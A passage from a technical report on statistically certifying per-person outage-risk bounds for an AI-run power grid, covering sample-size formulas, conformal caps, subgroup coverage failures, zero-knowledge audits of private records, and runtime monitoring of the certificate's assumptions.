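This is equivalent to calculating the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact binomial upper limit on the resident's risk, and checking that it is at most r. The table lists the number of runs that gives at least a 95 percent chance that all million residents pass, if each has the true risk in the first column.

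| Each resident's true risk | Runs needed | Failures allowed for each resident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (r/100) | 31,100 | 6 |
| 0.0001 (r/10) | 60,000 | 23 |
| 0.0005 (r/2) | about 330,000 | about 240 |

If every resident has a true risk of r/10, each has 6 failures on average in 60,000 runs, and the chance that any of the million has more than 23 is about 2.5 percent. The simulation would take one processor five days. The verifier would need many more runs to certify residents whose risk is close to the limit, about 11 million at a true risk of 0.0009.

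The choice of formula matters when the permitted risk is this small. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) describes two sound methods, the Clopper–Pearson limit and a simpler bound by Okamoto, also known as Hoeffding's bound. Under Okamoto's bound, the chance that the observed share of failures in n runs falls short of the true risk by at least ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Even with no failures, a verifier using this bound would need about 8.4 million runs to certify everyone, because the bound does not account for how little the number of failures varies when failures are rare.

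### Testing whether anyone comes to harm

The any-person bound needs far fewer runs. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5 percent chance that anyone goes over 8 hours in a month. The verifier can count a month's run as a failure if any resident goes over. If the true chance of failure were above 5 percent, the probability of 59 runs in a row without a failure would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. So 59 runs without a failure certify the limit with 95 percent confidence, whether the population is a village or a country.

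This number comes from a rule in nuclear engineering. Engineers simulate a reactor many times with randomly varied inputs and check an output such as a temperature. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) gives the formula as β = 1 − γᴺ, where N is here the number of runs. A share γ of all possible results fall below a certain level, and β is the probability that the largest result from the N runs exceeds that level. With β and γ both at 0.95, engineers use 59 runs. The German nuclear safety institute introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017).

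A verifier that applied the union bound twice would need about 336 million failure-free runs, far more than the direct test. It would start from the earlier risk limit of 5×10⁻⁸ for each resident, then divide α among a million residents to test those limits. Most of these runs are needed to rule out the possibility that a million tiny risks fall in a million different months, which the direct test checks by looking at whole months.

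The reverse mistake is to test everyone separately and treat the results as a joint guarantee. If two residents each go over 8 hours in 4 percent of months, but never in the same month, each meets a 5 percent limit, yet one of them goes over in 8 percent of months. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, warn that testing dependent outputs separately in this way can lead to false decisions about safety. They propose counting a run as a success only if every output is within its limit.

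The direct test can also certify the per-person bound, since nobody's risk is higher than the chance that someone is harmed. If nobody went over 8 hours in 3,000 runs, every resident's risk would be at most 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, however many residents there were. But that result would be very unlikely in a region this large. If each of the 20,000 streets had an independent 0.0001 risk of a long cut each month, about 86 percent of months would include at least one. Separate tests can certify the bound for each resident even when such cuts are common across the region.

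### Dividing the error unequally

*PrivCert* (2026), a method for certifying that data support the statements in a report, lets statements have unequal error shares as long as the shares add up to the total. For the power cuts, the verifier could split half of α among 1,000 residents on weak lines and the other half among everyone else. In 60,000 runs, it could then allow 30 failures for each resident on a weak line and 22 for each of the others, instead of 23 for everyone.

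Such a change makes it easier to pass people whose risk is closer to the limit, but also makes a wrong pass more likely for them. Each resident on a weak line would have an error share of 1 in 40,000, compared with about 1 in 40 million for the others. The verifier has to set the shares before the runs begin. Otherwise, it could give the largest shares to whoever happened to fail most often.

If an operator tests 100 policies on the residents and then chooses one that passes, the verifier has to divide the allowed error α by 100 as well as by N, which adds about 4,600 to the number of failure-free runs required. The operator can avoid this by choosing a policy using one set of runs and certifying only that policy using a new set.

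### Adding people and grouping them

A certificate does not cover anyone who was missing from the runs. To leave room for arrivals, the verifier can reserve half of α for them and give the jth arrival a share of

0.025/(j(j + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than 0.025, however many people arrive. The reserve raises the number of failure-free runs needed for the original million from 16,800 to 17,500. Covering the thousandth arrival takes about 17,500 runs, and covering the millionth takes about 31,300. The runs for an arrival have to include that person's address and circumstances. If arrivals affect who else loses power, the old results no longer apply to the original residents, and the verifier has to test them again.

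Grouping people into types can reduce the number of tests. If everyone in each of the six types from the earlier example had exactly the same risk, the verifier could follow one resident of each type and would need only about 4,800 failure-free runs. Averaging over people who merely look alike would give only a marginal guarantee, meaning a bound on their average risk.

### A personal cap for each resident

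An operator could give each resident a cap, a number of hours they will probably stay within next month, instead of testing everyone against 8 hours. A conformal method sets the cap from earlier months without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose the operator has a resident's totals for 19 earlier months, and these and the coming month's total are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect the probabilities. The coming month's total then exceeds all 19 earlier totals with probability at most 1/20, so the largest earlier total is a valid 95 percent cap.

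Suppose there are m earlier months and the permitted chance of going over the cap is δ. The cap is then the kth smallest total, where k is (m + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If m is below 1/δ − 1, k is larger than m, so the method cannot give a finite cap.

For a million residents to all stay within their caps at once with 95 percent probability, the union bound allows each resident a δ of 0.05/1,000,000, or one month over the cap in 20 million. The operator would then need about N/α months, or 20 million. This number grows in proportion to N because each resident's permitted risk shrinks as the population grows. The per-person bound keeps that risk at 0.001, so the number of runs it needs grows only with log N.

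*Conformal Risk Sharing* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) proves a separate guarantee that avoids this growth. It applies to any single score for a whole month, such as the largest number of hours that anyone loses. If the operator has scores from 19 earlier months and uses the highest as a common cap, there is a 95 percent probability that everyone stays within it next month. To get personal caps, the operator could use other data to set a provisional cap for each resident, then score each month by the largest ratio of any resident's lost hours to their provisional cap. Multiplying every provisional cap by the highest of the 19 monthly scores gives personal caps that hold jointly with 95 percent probability.

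A conformal cap is weaker evidence about a fixed threshold than the failure-free test. If Anna never goes over 8 hours in 999 months, her cap with δ = 0.001 is at most 8 hours. But someone with twice the permitted risk could also stay within 8 hours for all 999 months, as in the earlier example of 1,000 simulated months. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over the possible sets of earlier months, while the 3,000-run test limits the chance that someone whose risk is too high passes because of a lucky set.

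Pál and Makai show how much such caps can vary. They drew 58 values from a known distribution, noted the largest, and then repeated the draw 1,000 times. In 224 of the new samples, the largest value was higher than in the first.

### Sharing costs without raising anyone's cap too far

Kazlauskaite developed the method for groups that share the cost of rare events, such as members of a mutual insurance scheme. Sharing protects people from extreme losses, but it can raise the costs of members who had little risk to begin with, and they may leave. The method has three stages, each with its own data:

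1. Choose a rule for who shares with whom, for example that everyone pays an equal part of the pooled cost.
2. Choose what fraction of each person's cost goes into the pool.
3. Calculate each person's cap with and without sharing, and adopt the plan only if it stays within a harm budget.

The method calculates harm by adding up every increase in a person's cap and ignoring the decreases. The budget limits this sum to a chosen percentage of what all the caps would total without sharing. If the plan goes over the budget, everyone continues to bear their own cost.

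Kazlauskaite tested the method on electricity use by 153 households in a Portuguese energy cooperative over 69 weeks. The method used 35 weeks of data to set caps on consumption above the seasonal norm. Each household should exceed its cap with at most 10 percent probability.

| Harm budget | Share of cost pooled | Fall in total caps | Fall in caps for the highest-demand tenth | Average share of weeks within the cap |
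|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 20% | 28% | 91.4% |
| 20% | 93% | 51% | 82% | 91.4% |

Nearly all the households benefited because their unusual weeks rarely coincided. The union bound would require 1,529 weeks of calibration data, or about 29 years, to guarantee a 90 percent probability that all 153 would stay within their caps at once.

The harm budget limits a total, so it does not protect each household as the caps do. If all 153 households had equal caps, a 20 percent budget would permit one household's cap to rise to more than 31 times its original level while nobody else's rose. Equal pooling would not cause this, but a different sharing rule might. An operator who wanted to protect every household could also limit how much each cap can rise.

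The guarantee also fails if the future differs from the calibration data. Kazlauskaite ran a second test on 75 years of rainfall in 1,120 areas of central Europe, calculating payouts for wet winters. When the test years were chosen at random, pooling across the whole region cut the total caps by 27 percent, and people stayed within their caps about 92 percent of the time. When the method used earlier years to predict later ones, that rate fell to 87 percent with 10 years of calibration data and 74 percent with 50. Average losses were about 50 percent higher in the second half of the record than in the first, so the older years made the caps too low. Kazlauskaite recommends recalculating the caps regularly.

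### Groups that an overall guarantee misses

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for a group even when future cases resemble past ones. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) studied intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In their data, 71 percent of these alarms were false. Their AI system silences an alarm, keeps it, or refers it to a person. Its certificate guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of silenced alarms were genuine.

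Six percent of the alarms had no usable pulse signal, so the system had to judge them from the heart's electrical activity alone. The results below combine three repetitions of the experiment.

| Signals available | Alarms silenced | Genuine alarms among them | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,133 | 180 | 2.9% |
| No usable pulse signal | 213 | 16 | 7.5% |

The overall share stayed below 5 percent in every repetition, but the group without a pulse signal exceeded 5 percent in two of the three. The same alarms recur across repetitions, so the higher figure reflects fewer than 16 independent mistakes. But with a looser limit of 10 percent, the group exceeded it all three times. Syed and Yasaei point out that the guarantee worked as specified, since it never covered groups separately.

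Certifying the group separately would require more data from a group that has little, and would divide the allowed error further. The study had already found that such divisions make certification harder. When the researchers divided the error among 885 candidate rules for silencing alarms, they could certify a rule on held-out data in only 1 of 15 trials. They succeeded in 7 trials with 30 candidates, and in 8 when they used separate data to choose a suitable list of candidates. A hospital must also wait for more heart attacks to occur, whereas a grid operator can simulate more months. Syed and Yasaei suggest a less demanding remedy, which is never to silence an alarm that lacks a pulse signal.

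The method in Li and Yu's *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) can refuse to certify a bound. In one test, an AI system chose what to do about photographs of skin lesions, and a serious error meant sending a patient with cancer to routine follow-up. Li and Yu certified an error rate below 5 percent for skin cancers overall and for melanoma, which had 302 cases, but refused to certify it for squamous-cell carcinoma, which had 42. The system made no errors on those 42 cases, but after dividing the allowed error among rules and groups, they could show only that its error rate was below 21.6 percent. By their formula for groups with no errors, ln(error share)/ln(1 − limit), certifying a 5 percent limit required 199 cases.

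Small groups often have too little data to certify a bound. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to certify error rates separately for different types of request to an AI agent. In one dataset, only one type had enough data, with 167 calibration examples. In another, no type could be certified, because the largest had only 16 examples. The paper suggests pooling information across similar types, which again relies on an assumption about how similar they are.

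### People with no data of their own

Dividing a population into ever smaller groups eventually leaves one person in each. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study what a statistician can promise a new person without assuming anything about how outcomes depend on personal characteristics. In their example, a doctor predicts a range for how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges might be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

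Ideally, the 95 percent would hold for each patient given their own characteristics. Earlier researchers had proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. When characteristics vary continuously, the data almost never include anyone exactly like the new patient, so even if the method works well for similar patients, the data cannot rule out a sudden difference at that patient's exact characteristics.

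Barber and colleagues then ask only that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. A stricter overall guarantee can achieve this. If at most αg of all predictions fail, then at most α of the predictions for any such group fail, even if every failure falls in that group. Covering every group of 10 percent or more at 95 percent this way takes an overall guarantee of 99.5 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. For a group of one in a million, the permitted overall failure rate would be 0.05/1,000,000, the same share that the union bound gives each resident.

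A statistician can do better by naming the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show how to give a guarantee for every large enough group on a fixed list without making the ranges much wider than necessary, as long as the list is simple relative to the amount of data. The list could contain, for example, patients in set age bands, or all patients within some distance of one another on a similarity scale.

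Despite these results, a verifier can still certify a bound for each of a million named residents in a simulation. It can rerun the month for Anna, with her address and battery, as many times as it needs. The impossibility applies to people whose exact circumstances never recur in the data, such as a newcomer with an unusual battery. The comparative bound is even harder to support with data. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that distribution-free ranges for a treatment's effect on one person have infinite expected length.

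### Why real records have to be pooled

Outside a simulation, certifying the bound for one person takes 250 years of failure-free records, and certifying it for a million people takes 1,400 years. Anna will have moved and the operator will have replaced the lines long before that many records can be collected.

The operator therefore has to pool records. In one year, the region's 20,000 streets provide 240,000 street-months. With a test that allows no failures, this would be enough to certify an average risk of at most 0.001 in each of up to 36 equal groups of streets. But if every street had a true risk of 0.0001, there would be about 24 long cuts that year, and at least one group would almost certainly fail the test.

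With ten groups of 2,000 streets, the operator could allow 11 long cuts in each group. A group with a true risk of 0.0001 would have 2.4 on average, so all ten would almost certainly pass. However, each certificate covers only the average risk across 2,000 streets, so it can miss a minority at high risk, as with the faulty transformer. A group in which 20 streets had ten times the permitted risk and the rest had almost none would also have about 2.4 long cuts a year and would pass. The operator also has to choose the groups before looking at the records, because of the reference-class problem.

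These figures are based on the assumption that street-months are independent, which is false when a storm cuts off a hundred streets at once. A year without a severe storm provides little evidence about the risk from storms, no matter how many streets the operator observes.

Pooled records are more useful for checking the world model than for replacing it. If the model predicts 2.4 long cuts a year for a group of streets and the operator records 15 separate ones, the model is almost certainly wrong about that group. The operator should then correct the model before relying on its simulations, however many months they cover.

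## Auditing a person-level model without exposing the people in it

The model that protects Anna from long power cuts also holds information that could harm her in ways the 8-hour limit doesn't cover. If it records which street every resident is on each hour, it gains 720 million location entries a month, alongside lists of who uses a ventilator and who depends on a carer. A burglar could use this data to find empty homes, an insurer to find sick people, and a government to follow its critics.

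The operator can delete some of the data. To calculate Anna's risk for the rest of the month, the verifier may need only her current street, her battery's charge and her hours lost so far, not where she lost them. But once the operator deletes her location history, neither Anna nor an auditor can check whether her total was right.

### Synthetic people, coarse types and personal checks

The operator could give auditors a synthetic population, made up of invented residents who statistically resemble the real ones. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that synthetic data shifts privacy risk onto people with unusual records instead of removing it. A generator blends common records together, but a rare one can leave a detectable trace. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) also reports that privacy attacks succeed more often against outliers and minorities.

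A per-person bound on harm is most likely to fail for people in rare circumstances. If the synthetic data generator leaves out the only ventilator user at the end of a weak power line, the auditor never checks that person's risk, but if it reproduces them faithfully, the auditor may recognise them.

Another option is to publish results only for types of resident, but this protects privacy only if each type contains many people. Suppose 1,000 ventilator users are scattered at random across the region's 20,000 streets. About 95 percent of them would be the only one on their street, so "ventilator user, Mill Street" identifies someone almost as well as a name. Leaving out the street hides them, but it also combines results from good lines with results from faulty ones, as in the faulty-transformer example.

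Residents could also run the check themselves. The operator would publish the risk for every combination of street, battery and hours lost, and Anna's phone would look hers up without sending anything. This works for an audit, but it leaves out people without a phone, and no one learns whether the bound holds for everyone. The AI system also can't make an exception for a ventilator user it doesn't know about.

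### Proofs about secret records

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance uses such proofs to show that its published total of customer balances includes every account in its records, and that no account has a negative net balance. Without the second condition, the exchange could understate what it owes by adding fake accounts with large debts. Like a per-person bound, this condition applies to each account separately.

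The system works in four steps:

1. The exchange computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each customer's identity and balances.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. Changing any balance would change the root.
3. It proves that every account in the tree counts towards the totals and has a net balance of at least zero.
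4. Each customer receives the few hashes needed to recompute the root from their own balances, and checks that it matches.

Binance splits its customers into batches of 864. It reported that generating a proof for one batch takes about 110 seconds on a 32-core server, and checking it takes less than a millisecond. It planned to cover all its customers in two hours with 1,000 servers, for about $1,000. *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023), an assessment by the security company Hacken, put the number of accounts at about 43 million.

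If a proof about power cuts needed as much computation per person, covering the region's million residents would take one server about 35 hours and cost about $20. The operator could prove that nobody's recorded total was over 8 hours. To prove a bound on risk, it could publish the table of risks that residents' phones would use, let auditors check it, and then prove, without revealing any resident's record, that every record matches an entry with a risk of at most 0.001.

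A valid proof can still be misleading. Ciattaglia and colleagues found that the program did not check the range of one price variable, which would have let the exchange invent debts. Binance fixed the flaw, but nobody could rely on the earlier proofs. The exchange could also leave customers out of the tree. It can see who downloads the data needed for the check, so it knows whose absence would probably go unnoticed. Similarly, a proof about the power cuts would cover only people on the register, and it would still be valid if their addresses were false.

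Audits that rely on snapshots can also miss changes made between them. *Notus* (Xin, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an exchange could reduce a customer's recorded balance after the customer checks it, pass an audit, and restore the balance before the customer checks again. The proposed system links each snapshot to the previous one, so a later check reveals any tampering in between. Updating the records of a million users took about three minutes on eight 32-core machines.

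The operator may want to keep the grid model secret as well. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, prove that a secret system meets a public specification. Their largest example had about two million states and took under half an hour to prove and check. But their specifications cover only what a system can do, and they leave how likely it is to do it to future work. They also warn that the public specification or certificate could reveal the system. Ammann lists private certificates among the problems that need more research, along with ensuring that a proof is about the system actually in use.

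The comparative bound would need a proof about two policies. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) gives an idea of the cost. It priced a cryptographic audit of how a recommender system would respond to changed inputs at $8,456.

### When totals are enough

An auditor would need no personal records if totals alone could show whether the operator kept its promise. In *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification*, Armstrong (2026) considers a verifier who uses either an aggregate record A or individual records Y to decide whether a service is working as promised or has degraded. Armstrong proves that the verifier does not need Y if, once A is known, Y contains no further evidence about the state of the service. For example, each person's record might be the aggregate plus random noise that is independent of both the aggregate and the state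 of the service.

Under this assumption, for any permitted rate of false alarms, the best test based on A detects degradation at least as often as the best test based on Y, and using Y along with A does not improve detection. This is because a verifier who has A can generate artificial individual records with the right distribution, then run any test on those.

Counts of failures can meet the condition. If everyone in a category has the same independent chance of a failure, then for a given number of failures every list of names is equally likely, so the names add no evidence beyond the count. The category still needs enough people. In Armstrong's example, each person's chance of a failure is 20 percent normally and 80 percent when the service has degraded, and the verifier accepts a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The best test detects degradation 40 percent of the time with one person,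 70 percent with two and 88 percent with three.

The assumption fails if the fault lies in how the system treats some people compared with others. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 residents goes over 8 hours each month. A working system picks that resident by a new lottery each time, and a faulty one always picks Anna. As in the earlier tables, the totals are identical, so a test based on them can do no better than chance. With names, two months are enough to tell the systems apart, because the faulty one always picks the same person twice, while the lottery does so only once in 1,000 times. The pattern of variation between individuals depends on whether the system is faulty, so it can't be treated as noise.

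The yearly count of repeat cases, which can reveal a hidden minority, would also show this pattern. The operator can publish the count without names, but someone still has to link each resident's records to calculate it.

### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor with limited access can combine several checks that miss different errors.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
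|---|---|---|
| Draw residents at random and recompute their risks | Widespread mistakes in records or calculations | Mistakes that affect few people; people missing from the register |
| Search for the record with the highest risk | A rare combination of circumstances that breaks the limit | False records; errors in the world model |
| Compare predicted and recorded harm for each type | A model that is wrong about a whole type | A small group at high risk within a type |
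| Let residents see and contest their own entries | Wrong addresses, missing batteries, omitted people | Errors affecting people who don't check or can't recognise a mistake |

The auditor might inspect a random sample of 3,000 records. If 1,000 of the million records were wrong, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only the 50 records for one street were wrong, the chance would be just 14 percent. The operator should publish the root of a Merkle tree of the records before the auditor draws the sample, so that the operator can't correct the chosen records afterwards. To find people missing from the register, the auditor has to use another source, for example by visiting randomly chosen addresses and asking who lives there.

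An auditor can search for the highest risk using invented records, so the search need not expose anyone. If each record gives one of 20,000 streets, one of five battery sizes and whether the person has a carer, there are 200,000 possible records, and the auditor could try them all. If there are too many to try, a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

Auditors should compare predicted harm with harm recorded in outage data that the operator does not control, such as readings from residents' own meters. Otherwise, the same mistake could affect both the prediction and the record.

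Contesting an entry takes effort. Binance asks customers to download a program, log in and download their data before they can check it. If 1 percent of residents checked their entries and the operator left out 100 people at random, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 noticed. The chance would be higher if the operator knew who usually checked, or if the missing people were mostly those without internet access. Residents also need someone independent to hear their complaints, since the operator could ignore them.

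### When the certificate lapses

A certificate applies to a particular policy, world model and set of residents. If Anna moves house or her battery fails, her result lapses. If the AI system compares residents' lost hours, either change may also affect other people's risks. A new policy voids everyone's result, as does a change in behaviour that the model did not allow for, such as households no longer turning down their heating when asked.

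Updates to a learned world model have similar effects. Yu notes that a new model of how the world changes can invalidate the safety margins calculated with the old one, and a software revision can invalidate timing limits. An operator should therefore list what each part of the certificate depends on, and set an expiry date in case a change goes unnoticed.

Run-time monitoring can detect some of these changes. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that track the wealth of an imaginary gambler betting against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation, using only bets that cannot increase expected wealth if the model is right. The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the chance of any alarm is at most α, however long the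 monitor runs.

Protecting each person makes such a monitor slow. With α = 0.05, a single monitor raises the alarm at a wealth of 20. If each of the 20,000 streets has its own monitor and the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5 percent, each monitor must reach a wealth of 400,000. A fair bet on an event with a probability of 0.001 can multiply wealth by at most 1,000. A monitor that tracks only whether its street had a long cut each month therefore needs at least two long cuts before it can raise an alarm.

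Pooling the streets gives faster evidence about the region but can hide local faults. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, an agent's moves should succeed between 65 and 85 percent of the time. A steady wind raises the rate to 95 percent in one direction and lowers it to 55 percent in the other. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall rate is 75 percent, so a monitor that ignores direction detects no fault. Their monitors can account for features such as direction or location. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues similarly found in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states helped detect local violations.

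Monitoring the assumptions behind the certificate is better than waiting for residents to go over 8 hours. The earlier four-state model assumed that no cut lasts longer than 4 hours and that no resident's chance of a new cut is above 0.00025 an hour. A single 5-hour cut disproves the first assumption, so testing it doesn't require statistics. Testing the second requires a betting monitor.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and the responsible authority for each monitored assumption. For the power cuts, the plan might look like this:

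| Assumption | Alarm | Response and deadline | Who lifts the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut lasts over 4 hours | One longer cut | Restore the street immediately and exempt it from planned cuts | Safety engineer |
| New cuts are rare enough on every street | A betting monitor reaches its alarm level | Return to a separately certified rota within an hour | Regulator |
| The register includes everyone | One confirmed omission | Add the person that day, using worst-case values for unknown facts | Auditor |
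| The certified policy is the one in use | The program's hash changes | Block the new program before it controls any switches | Regulator |

Monitoring can itself expose people because it needs a steady supply of data about them. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, offer a protocol that lets an outside monitor learn only whether a system meets a specification. After the initial setup, the protocol needs only one message per observation.

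These methods limit false alarms but not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm does not renew a certificate. An operator also can't restore a certificate just by adjusting the model until an alarm stops. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes using alarms to trigger interventions and updates, but warns that repeated testing and retraining cannot guarantee that the updated certificate is valid everywhere. The verifier has to check the bound again for everyone the change could affect. Yu found little direct evidence that this recheck can be automated for continuously updated world models.
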